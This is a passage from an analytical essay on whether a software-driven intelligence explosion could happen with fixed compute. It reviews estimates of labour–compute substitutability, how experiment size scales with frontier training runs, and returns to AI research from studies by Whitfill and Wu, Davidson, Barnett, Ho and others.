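Greenblatt also suggested a model without the CES function that could still produce a low ceiling. In this model, more compute always helps, but extra labour can multiply progress only up to a fixed limit, whatever the amount of compute. This would happen if researchers eventually ran out of ways to improve an experiment. He found such a model somewhat plausible but remained sceptical of limits as low as tenfold.

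### Companies with slower researchers

Later in 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, developed the thought experiment into an estimate. They compared three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute, but over very different lengths of time:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
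| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Today's median | Similar to today's mix | Among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so it should bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and his best guess is about 20-fold. With α = 0.5, a 20-fold speed-up requires a ρ above −0.23.

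The comparison works only if adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why it might not. Large teams duplicate more work, so Greenblatt and Lifland give AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp but cut SlowCorp's staff only to a fifth of NormalCorp's. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than sheer numbers. Companies may already have found a good balance between staff and chips, in which case changing it in either direction would do more harm than good. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

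Greenblatt doubts that this last effect is large, since the field has remained productive while research compute grew more than ten-million-fold. He also asks readers to imagine aliens whose researchers are as slow as SlowCorp's. These aliens would be wrong to worry that faster researchers wouldn't help. He argues that we should not assume our position is different from theirs unless we have specific evidence that returns to labour run out at the human level.

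In the 2025 online discussion of *Slow corporations*, Davidson called the appeal to growing compute a strawman, because a careful sceptic would count near-frontier experiments. But he added that people who believe in compute bottlenecks had rarely said which formula they meant.

Another reader objected that research practices have adapted to today's mix of people and chips. SlowCorp would flounder because it would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time to finish a normal large training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and do much better. That company is the fairer comparison, but this reader could not imagine it well enough to guess its speed. I think the objection considerably weakens the estimate of 20. It also suggests that AutomatedCorp would start slowly and improve as its AI researchers learned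 to work with so few chips each, much as Jones's explanation of the long-run estimates implies.

### Later work on the ceiling

Research can have a speed limit even when compute is plentiful. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that the standard growth equation lets an infinite workforce make infinite progress immediately, even though some work has to happen in sequence. As an alternative, Phil Trammell proposes combining research effort with the current level of software in a CES function with a negative ρ. The current level of software then limits how fast even a huge workforce can make progress. This limit rises as software improves, unlike the ceiling from fixed compute. Trammell's version is more realistic but harder to estimate.

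Epoch AI's later piece, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves, and that correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But it also argues that those analyses overlooked innovations that help mainly in large training runs. Fixed compute would limit such innovations, which makes an explosion look less likely.

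Theoretical papers from 2026 do not settle how strong the bottleneck is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiment compute among several shortages that could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

Whitfill and Wu provide the most direct replacement for the manufacturing estimate, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Measuring compute in the ordinary way, they estimated a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, at which more labour can raise research effort without limit. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they found a σ statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make extra labour almost useless without more experiments. In their post, they leaned towards the second result but did not put great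 weight on it.

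## Whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs

Whitfill and Wu's two results can both be right if useful experiments keep getting bigger. Whether fixed compute would stop an explosion then depends largely on whether experiments must grow as fast as frontier training runs.

### Two estimates from the same spending

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations of one company in one year. For each, they estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. If companies keep the cost of their research as low as possible, σ can be read from how they respond to prices:

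compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies' use of compute per researcher rose so steeply that σ was estimated at 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves.

The near-frontier version replaces compute with experiments. The price of an experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute in frontier training, divided by the benefit from extrapolation. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and both frontier runs and compute per researcher grow 100-fold. Compute costs a tenth as much and the company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher, so σ is 2 when compute is the input. In the near-frontier version, σ is 0 because an experiment costs ten times as much and the company still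 runs the same number per researcher.

| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, so Whitfill and Wu treat their estimate of −0.10 as zero. The estimate's standard error is 0.42 once they allow for errors in the underlying data, so values up to about 0.7 also fit. The raw-compute figure for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to show whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

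Whitfill and Wu describe all these checks as similar to their main results, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, which makes the inputs mild complements, close to Cobb-Douglas. For that check, they assumed that better software also makes experiments cheaper, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Under that assumption, the price of compute fell even faster than the price of chips, so the companies' response to the price change looks weaker.

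### The fixed ratio behind the near-frontier estimate

Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute and assumed that its research compute was one third of that in every year. They took this ratio from a report by the news outlet The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, because that number depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which never changes in the data. The estimate of σ therefore comes entirely from changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot. The result also contains a tension, because if experiments and researchers were perfect complements, a company would keep the number of experiments per researcher constant, but these companies hired many more people while their assumed number of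 experiments stayed the same.

The fixed ratio also weakens their reason for preferring the near-frontier version. They argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate does change. However, research compute in their data is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute puts the same quantity on both sides of the equation. That would lower the estimate even if the raw-compute version were right and noise were the only problem with the data.

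Wu's later work suggests that one third is far too low. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other research for every dollar it spent on final training runs in 2024. The figure was about seven dollars at Z.ai and three and a half at MiniMax. An error of constant size would not affect σ, because the regression uses only changes within each company, but a change in the ratio as compute became cheaper would affect it. The ratio may well have changed. Epoch AI noted that the growth of training runs slowed around the time of GPT-5 while companies kept building data centres, which left them with more compute relative to the size of their runs.

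The near-frontier estimate is therefore weak evidence about σ. Useful experiments may have to grow with frontier runs, but Whitfill and Wu's regression assumes this and doesn't test it.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

In deriving their conditions for an explosion, Whitfill and Wu assume that the supply of experiments stays fixed while AI labour grows. The conditions are r > 1 for substitutes, r × (1 − α) > 1 under Cobb-Douglas, and β < 0 for complements.

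In his Forethought note, Davidson rejects that assumption, arguing that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If both inputs double, a CES function gives twice the research effort whatever the value of ρ. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1 in all three cases, and the speed ceiling rises with software. The adjustment that made Whitfill and Wu's inputs complements would therefore also stop complementarity from blocking an explosion.

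A sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a given ability lose their value as the best models improve. Davidson considers a version of this objection in which a useful experiment always takes 1% of a company's compute, so the company can run only 100 at a time, even with better software.

The company could escape this limit for a while by holding its best model's capability constant. Each new version would take less compute to train, and so would experiments of a similar size. The company would get a growing number of equally able AI researchers, and could later use them and the more efficient software to train a much more capable model. But in the meantime it would learn little about which methods work for more capable models.

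Davidson has two replies to the objection that experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. He also thinks the objection implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed in the decade before his note, but it did not slow. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that decade, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments by the end of it.

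The growth equation shows how strong this second reply could be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 14 doublings. If progress had depended only on near-frontier experiments, and their number had stayed constant, then with Davidson and Houlden's median β of 0.25, progress would have become about 12 times slower as ideas got harder to find.

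But people may have been the scarcer input for most of that period. If so, hiring could have kept progress going, and experiments would become the main limit only after AI made labour abundant. The world total may also be the wrong measure. A company that raises its budget for each model from $1 million to $100 million can still run as many tests at a thousandth of full size if its research budget also grows a hundredfold. Davidson's history is good evidence that near-frontier experiments were not the only limit on past progress, but weaker evidence about a company with millions of AI researchers.

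### How much cheaper experiments must become

Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version and Davidson's reply are two ends of a range. Better software might increase the supply of useful experiments, but more slowly than it increases the AI workforce. Let κ (kappa) be the number of times the supply of useful experiments doubles when software efficiency doubles once on fixed hardware. κ is 0 if experiments must fully keep pace with frontier runs, and 1 if the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments after each doubling.

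Suppose the inputs are strong complements and AI labour is already abundant. Research effort then grows in step with the supply of experiments, as A^κ. Putting this into the growth equation, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(κλ − β). Progress accelerates if κλ is larger than β, or equivalently if

κ × r > 1

Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort grows as A^(1 − α + ακ), so the condition is r × (1 − α + ακ) > 1. The lowest κ that allows an explosion is:

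| r (= λ/β) | Strong complements | Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 0 |

According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* range from 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson and Houlden's median values of λ and β give 2.4. Their 1.2 is the deflated r, which does not belong in this table.

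These thresholds are demanding. At r = 1.2, ten doublings of software would have to raise the supply of useful experiments more than 320-fold. A company that now gets reliable answers from tests 1/1,000 the size of its largest training run would then need to get them from tests about 1/320,000 the size. At r = 2.4, an 18-fold increase would be enough.

κ also affects how fast progress speeds up or slows down. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, ten doublings later each new doubling takes 5.7 times as long as at the start if κ is 0. It takes about 30% less time if κ is 0.5, and about 90% less if κ is 1.

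Whitfill and Wu assume that the benefit from extrapolation is constant. If AIs doing research became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, κ would rise even if no individual run needed less compute.

Some software progress, however, enlarges the AI research workforce without helping experiments, because AI researchers mainly use inference compute, whereas many experiments consist of training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces how much a model must hold in memory while it generates text. In the original tests, it made a model about 12 times faster at generating text but hardly changed its training time. If all software progress were like this, κ would be close to 0 even if tiny experiments were perfectly informative. Such progress helps experiments more if they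 increasingly involve running models, for example to produce training data.

A constant κ is a simplification. Online, readers of Whitfill and Wu's work discussed a fuller model that separates research into more efficient experiments from research into more efficient AI labour. If experiments and AI labour are complements in that model, an explosion normally needs returns above 1 in both kinds of research.

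### Algorithms that help mainly at large scale

κ would be low if the most important ideas looked useless in small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that this has usually been the case. Josephson belonged to the University of Chicago team that wrote *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The team divided algorithms into those that help at every scale and those that help only, or mainly, with a lot of compute.

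They measured each algorithm's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a model would need to perform equally well without it. They estimated the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 from published results. In their own experiments, three changes that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent algorithms account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains.

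The team's experiments support this less well than the published results do. They trained language models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns):

| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
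| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The team expected the effects of the bottom two changes to depend on scale, and both were less harmful in the larger model. But neither beat the unmodified model at either size. The changes that were supposed to help at every scale lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size. Every row moved towards 1, or no effect. The team tested only two sizes and stopped training far short of completion, so these results can't show what would happen in a model a thousand times larger.

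Josephson also conflates the scale at which an algorithm helps most with the scale at which researchers can first identify it. An algorithm can give its largest gains in large models and still show some promise in small ones. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may often first identify such algorithms in small experiments. The transformer is an example. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The transformer matched a rival translation system that had taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, 30 times as much.

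In reply to Davidson, Josephson points out that "small" experiments have grown. A test on hundreds of modern chips is small beside a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He suspects that companies find scale-dependent algorithms through such mid-sized tests rather than constant frontier runs. This concedes part of Davidson's case, because a company with frozen hardware could still run mid-sized tests. The remaining question is how fast the minimum useful size of those tests rises.

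Gundlach and colleagues provide better evidence that gains depend on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer as developers first used it.

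Correcting a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Researchers had derived the old rule largely from small models. It worked about as well as the new one at the sizes they had tested, and wasted compute only in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the corrected rule together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain each.

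Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make better algorithms harder to discover as well as harder to benefit from. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better. Their own method partly addresses this problem. By comparing several model sizes instead of one, they detected the transformer's growing advantage using models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier. Researchers who did this routinely could spot a scale-dependent idea early, if its advantage grew steadily with model size. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test, which made their task easier.

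Their headline figures also depend on long extrapolations. The 352-fold gain applies to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, far larger than any they trained, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. They warn that better settings for the LSTM could shrink the gap.

Even where gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a company whose hardware stopped growing could still make some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that, in this case, better algorithms may bring more improvement at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. A company whose hardware stopped growing today would still have a very large budget. It would lose the gains that appear only at scales it could never reach, and it might struggle to find the others with small experiments.

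### The size of past experiments

To see how much compute researchers had used to develop new algorithms, Barnett listed 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute in the experiments that each original paper reported. A quarter of the innovations needed almost none, because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and required only short tests. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

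Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the compute required grew 2.53-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for the training runs of notable models. The experiments behind these innovations therefore shrank by about 38% a year relative to those training runs. This fits Davidson's view that near-frontier experiments are not essential, but the experiments still grew quickly in absolute terms.

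These growth rates allow a rough estimate of κ. Software efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year over the period, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Effective compute therefore grew about 7.2-fold a year in the experiments and 11.6-fold in the training runs. This means experiments grew roughly as the 0.8 power of training runs. If useful experiments must scale this way, each software doubling on fixed hardware raises the effective compute an experiment needs by a factor of 2^0.8. The same chips can then run 2^0.2 times as many experiments, which makes κ about 0.2. Barnett's confidence interval for the growth in experiments gives a range for κ of about 0.1 to 0.3.

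With strong complements, that estimate is too low for an explosion at any value of r in the table of thresholds. But it is probably an underestimate. Researchers may have run bigger experiments because they had more chips, not because they needed to. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would test at smaller scales and stop unpromising runs earlier. The compute used per innovation also rises as ideas get harder to find, an effect that β already includes.

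Other gaps in the data could push the estimate the other way. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, later work that confirmed an idea in large models, and secret research at leading companies. If these took a growing share of compute, κ would be lower. His count of 36 also weights a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so the half that researchers could have found with little compute may not account for half of the progress.

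### What small models can predict

In favourable cases, researchers can already extrapolate a long way from small experiments. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that small experiments can't establish by themselves that their results will hold at larger scales, so researchers have to check with larger ones. A company could therefore use small tests for most of its research and still need some near-frontier runs, and better software might not let it do more of those.

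Small tests can also mislead because of problems that careful researchers can fix. AI companies often train small models to choose data for a large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) shows that minor changes to the training settings can reverse which data look better. Part of the problem is that researchers usually train on every dataset with the same settings, though different datasets need different ones. Lowering the small models' learning rate, so that each training step changed them less, took almost no extra compute. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the results then closely matched those of carefully tuned large runs.

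*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with size and data. Earlier researchers had concluded that these formulas were unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues recovered them from models as small as 4 million parameters, which take less than an hour to train on one chip. But small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When the team tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no pattern appeared. With 64 combinations the pattern was clear but imprecise, and it gave accurate predictions only with 256.

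About 8% of the combinations tested came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Small experiments therefore need a much more thorough search, which helps explain why they have so often seemed to fail. Automated researchers would be well suited to organising these searches. If this is the main reason small tests mislead, abundant AI labour could raise κ considerably.

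Lourie and colleagues used their approach to work out where normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range, should go in a transformer. The field had taken years to settle this. Their small models pointed to the arrangement that works better as models grow. But the largest model they tested had only 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate exact performance. They also left out research on training data, which may require different methods.

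Most of this evidence concerns the initial training of language models. Sanderson, Gundlach, Barnett and their colleagues all leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Barnett notes that work done after initial training has usually needed much less compute, so experiments on it would also need less. But he expects this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

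Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence mixed. They write that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. That claim is less certain than it sounds because it rests on Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate, but "mixed" is otherwise a fair description. Past experiments did not grow as fast as frontier runs, so a κ of 0 looks too pessimistic. A κ near 1 would require small tests to stay informative as the gap between them and frontier runs widens, and the published experiments don't cover a large enough gap to show that.

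## Crediting past software progress to researchers or to compute

Every condition for a software intelligence explosion includes r, the returns to research. Modelers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. But AI companies hired researchers and bought chips over the same years, so either could have produced most of the progress.

The comparison comes from the growth equation. Software improves at a steady rate only if growing research effort exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case

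r = g_A ÷ g_F

where g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency and g_F is the growth rate of research effort. Under Cobb-Douglas, effort grows at a weighted average of the rates for experiment compute and labour:

g_F = α · g_K + (1 − α) · g_L

The compute share, α, is the fraction of the credit for software progress that goes to compute. A rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that software efficiency, experiment compute and staff all triple every year, which makes r equal to 1 whatever α is. But α matters once compute stops growing, because an explosion then requires deflated r, which is r × (1 − α), to be above 1. Deflated r is 1, exactly at the threshold, if researchers deserve all the credit, and 0 if compute does. More years of data wouldn't help estimate α as long as compute and staff kept growing at the same rate.

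*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how badly this kind of overlap can weaken evidence. American productivity and the number of American scientists rose so closely together that 67 years of data provide only about 3 years' worth of information for estimating λ and β separately. The data did not even rule out the possibility that the number of scientists had no effect on productivity. Separating the effects of staff and compute at AI companies is harder still because only a few years of data are available.

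### Counting researchers

Most published estimates of r come from counts of people or papers. For each of four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues counted how many authors published on the subject each year and found one published figure for how fast the software had improved. They started from a deliberately vague guess, with a 90% range for r from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that one figure.

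| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The highest estimate, for logic-problem solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms have had at least as much impact as hardware.

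Other work uses these numbers. *GATE* takes its default return of 1.25 from the same paper, and Forethought's estimates start from the 1.4 for computer vision. None of the four estimates includes compute, though Erdil and colleagues warn that growing compute for experiments may also have driven software progress. If it did, and if compute grew faster than the number of authors, the author counts understate the growth of research effort and the estimates of r are too high.

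The fifth case, the chess program Stockfish, uses a different input, the number of tests its developers run each day on a shared network of computers. Each test is an experiment, so this input is closer to experiment compute than to staff. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is lower than the central estimate for any of the other fields. One chess program isn't enough to show that crediting compute always lowers r, but Stockfish is the only one of the five cases with detailed data, including more than 250 measurements of its strength.

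*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, applied the same method with counts of papers instead of authors. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, though the ranges for the three fields overlap heavily. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the awkward result that their estimates of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. They hope the ratio λ/β is still about right, even though the data aren't enough to determine either number.

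### Sharing the credit at OpenAI

Papers are a poor measure of the work inside an AI company, which publishes little and spends heavily on chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. They express growth in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or 3.0, each year.

| Quantity | Logarithmic growth rate | Yearly multiple |
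|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Ho and Whitfill set the compute share at 0.67. With compute growing at 1.3 a year and labour at 0.85, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. Software grew at 1.1 a year, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96. At that value, software could nearly sustain its own progress if compute kept pace with AI labour. With compute fixed, r is multiplied by labour's share, which lowers it to 0.96 × 0.33, or 0.32, and progress slows from the start. The same adjustment lowers the estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6, so all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates end up below 1.

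Changing only the compute share in their calculation shows how much depends on it:

| Compute share (α) | r | Deflated r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all credit to staff) | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1 (all credit to compute) | 0.85 | 0 |

The estimate of r barely changes, but deflated r falls from above the threshold to zero. The break-even share is about 16%, so at these growth rates even a modest role for compute prevents an explosion.

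Compute could matter a lot without having this effect if only near-frontier experiments are useful, as Whitfill and Wu tended to think, because the supply of useful experiments may then not have grown at all. In that case, all of OpenAI's progress would have happened with a fixed supply, and under Cobb-Douglas deflated r would be 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.29, for any compute share below 1. That would not help if experiments and labour are strong complements, as Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate implies.

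### Reading the compute share from spending

Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, adding their stock compensation, and including a broader set of research costs raises compute's share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill average the two percentages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a similar, older estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

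Epoch AI's larger estimate of OpenAI's research and development compute would support a higher share for compute. If everything except final training runs counts as research, compute spending is about $4.5 billion, or 87% of the total for compute and salaries. The share is somewhat lower if the total also includes stock compensation.

Using an input's share of spending to measure its usefulness relies on an argument from economics. Suppose a company spends twice as much on compute as on researchers. One percent more compute then costs twice as much as one percent more researchers. If the company has balanced its budget well, the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of research, so the extra compute must also add twice as much research. Ho and Whitfill justify this step by assuming competitive markets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives it by assuming that companies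 minimise their costs, and adds that if they do this badly, their spending still reflects how valuable they believe each input is.

AI companies have several reasons to depart from this balance. They order chips years ahead, sometimes can't get as many as they want, and may buy more than their current research requires because they expect to serve more customers later. They also can't quickly hire more of the best researchers at any price. Such a company would gain more from an extra researcher than it would pay them, and compute's share of its budget would overstate compute's contribution.

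Researchers' guesses appear to give compute a lower share. Under Cobb-Douglas, the 40% slowdown that AI 2027's survey found for a tenth of the compute implies a share of 0.22. Greenblatt guessed that researchers would be 2.5 times slower with the same cut, which implies 0.4. But these answers describe the speed of progress, which depends on F^λ, so the implied shares have to be divided by λ. If λ is 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, they rise to 0.37 and 0.66. The second almost exactly matches Ho and Whitfill's figure, so the guesses may be closer to the budget share than they seem.

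### Rough estimates by Greenblatt and Kwa

Greenblatt's guess was part of an estimate for language models that he posted in an online discussion. He assumed that each year software improves about 3.5-fold and experiment compute grows 4-fold. He counted a yearly doubling of the workforce as only 1.6-fold growth in labour, to allow for duplicated work. Using a compute share of 0.4, he concluded that these figures supported an explosion.

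Another participant found a mistake in the arithmetic, and Greenblatt agreed. After the correction, r is 1.5 and deflated r is 0.9, just below the level needed for an explosion. If software improves 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, deflated r is 0.99. About half of the gap between Greenblatt's 0.9 and Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 comes from his lower compute share, and the rest comes from his growth rates.

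Greenblatt then changed how he converts training efficiency into AI labour, which mattered more than the correction. He had counted a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of AI labour, whereas Davidson counts it as two to account for more capable models. Greenblatt came to accept roughly Davidson's figure, which raises his deflated r to 1.8. After the discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that a software explosion is feasible from about 50% to about 60%.

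Ho and Whitfill leave the value of greater capability out of their main calculation. They note that the calculation holds for training efficiency only if the effective AI workforce grows in proportion to training compute. Doubling their result brings it to 0.63, still below 1. The value assigned to greater capability can also decide the result. The evidence for Davidson's figure comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

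Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, measured labour by the amount of code behind each improvement to a small AI training program that volunteers compete to speed up. Later improvements were smaller and needed more code. That fits steeply diminishing returns, but lines of code are a poor measure of researchers' time, and a small program may be running out of improvements sooner than AI research as a whole.

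One of the modelers behind the AI Futures Model, a later takeoff forecast, replied with figures for OpenAI that support the opposite conclusion. Staff and compute grow 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold a year, almost the same as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, but software improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That gives an r between 1.8, if compute gets all the credit, and 2.8, if labour does. The modeler did not treat this as a forecast of an explosion, because some kinds of research work may still have to wait for experiments.

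### How fast software has improved

The disagreement over software progress is therefore as important as the one over credit. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho collected estimates for language models:

| Estimate | Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
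| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |

Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. He expects the change from 3-fold to 10-fold to raise estimates of r several-fold. In Ho and Whitfill's formula it only about doubles r, because growth rates enter as logarithms and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. That puts r at 2.0 and deflated r at 0.66. The break-even compute share rises from 16% to 53%, so an explosion becomes possible at a share of 40% but still not at 67%. If each doubling of efficiency is also worth two doublings of labour, deflated r is about 1.3 even at a share of 67%.

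Researchers have to infer software efficiency from how much training compute different models needed to reach a given level of ability, and companies often keep the compute secret. Comparing pairs of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute, which would mean software improved more than 200 million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such extremes, but some assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one estimate up to nine times too high.

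Dividing one growth rate by another also assumes that software improved at a steady rate. If progress was accelerating, the calculation underestimates r, because research effort more than made up for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose OpenAI's yearly growth rate for software had been rising by 20% a year. With β at 0.25, Ho and Whitfill's r would then be about 1.6 instead of 0.96, and deflated r would be 0.52. Ho and Whitfill think that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have caused such an acceleration.

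The error can also be in the opposite direction. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year, while testing grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues obtained from the full record.

### Ideas from outside the company

Some of OpenAI's progress came from ideas developed outside the company. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that this idea owes much to work on computer vision. Companies have also adopted ideas from universities.

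Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them in the measure of research effort would lower its growth rate and raise r. But at a compute share of 0.67, deflated r would exceed 1 only if total effort had grown by less than about 44% a year, compared with more than 200% at OpenAI. This seems unlikely unless outside work contributed most of the ideas. Ho and Whitfill also mention that methods developed with little compute may not work at the scale of frontier models, which is a reason to give outside work less weight.

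Paper counts have the opposite problem, because they cover the whole academic field but miss unpublished work at companies. Erdil and colleagues add that the choice between a narrow count and a broad one matters most when a field is young. A small group of specialists can grow tenfold in a few years while the wider field they came from barely grows.

### Progress that came from better data

If most software progress came from better training data, it may be wrong to credit either research staff or experiment compute. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone explain recent progress. At 10-fold a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

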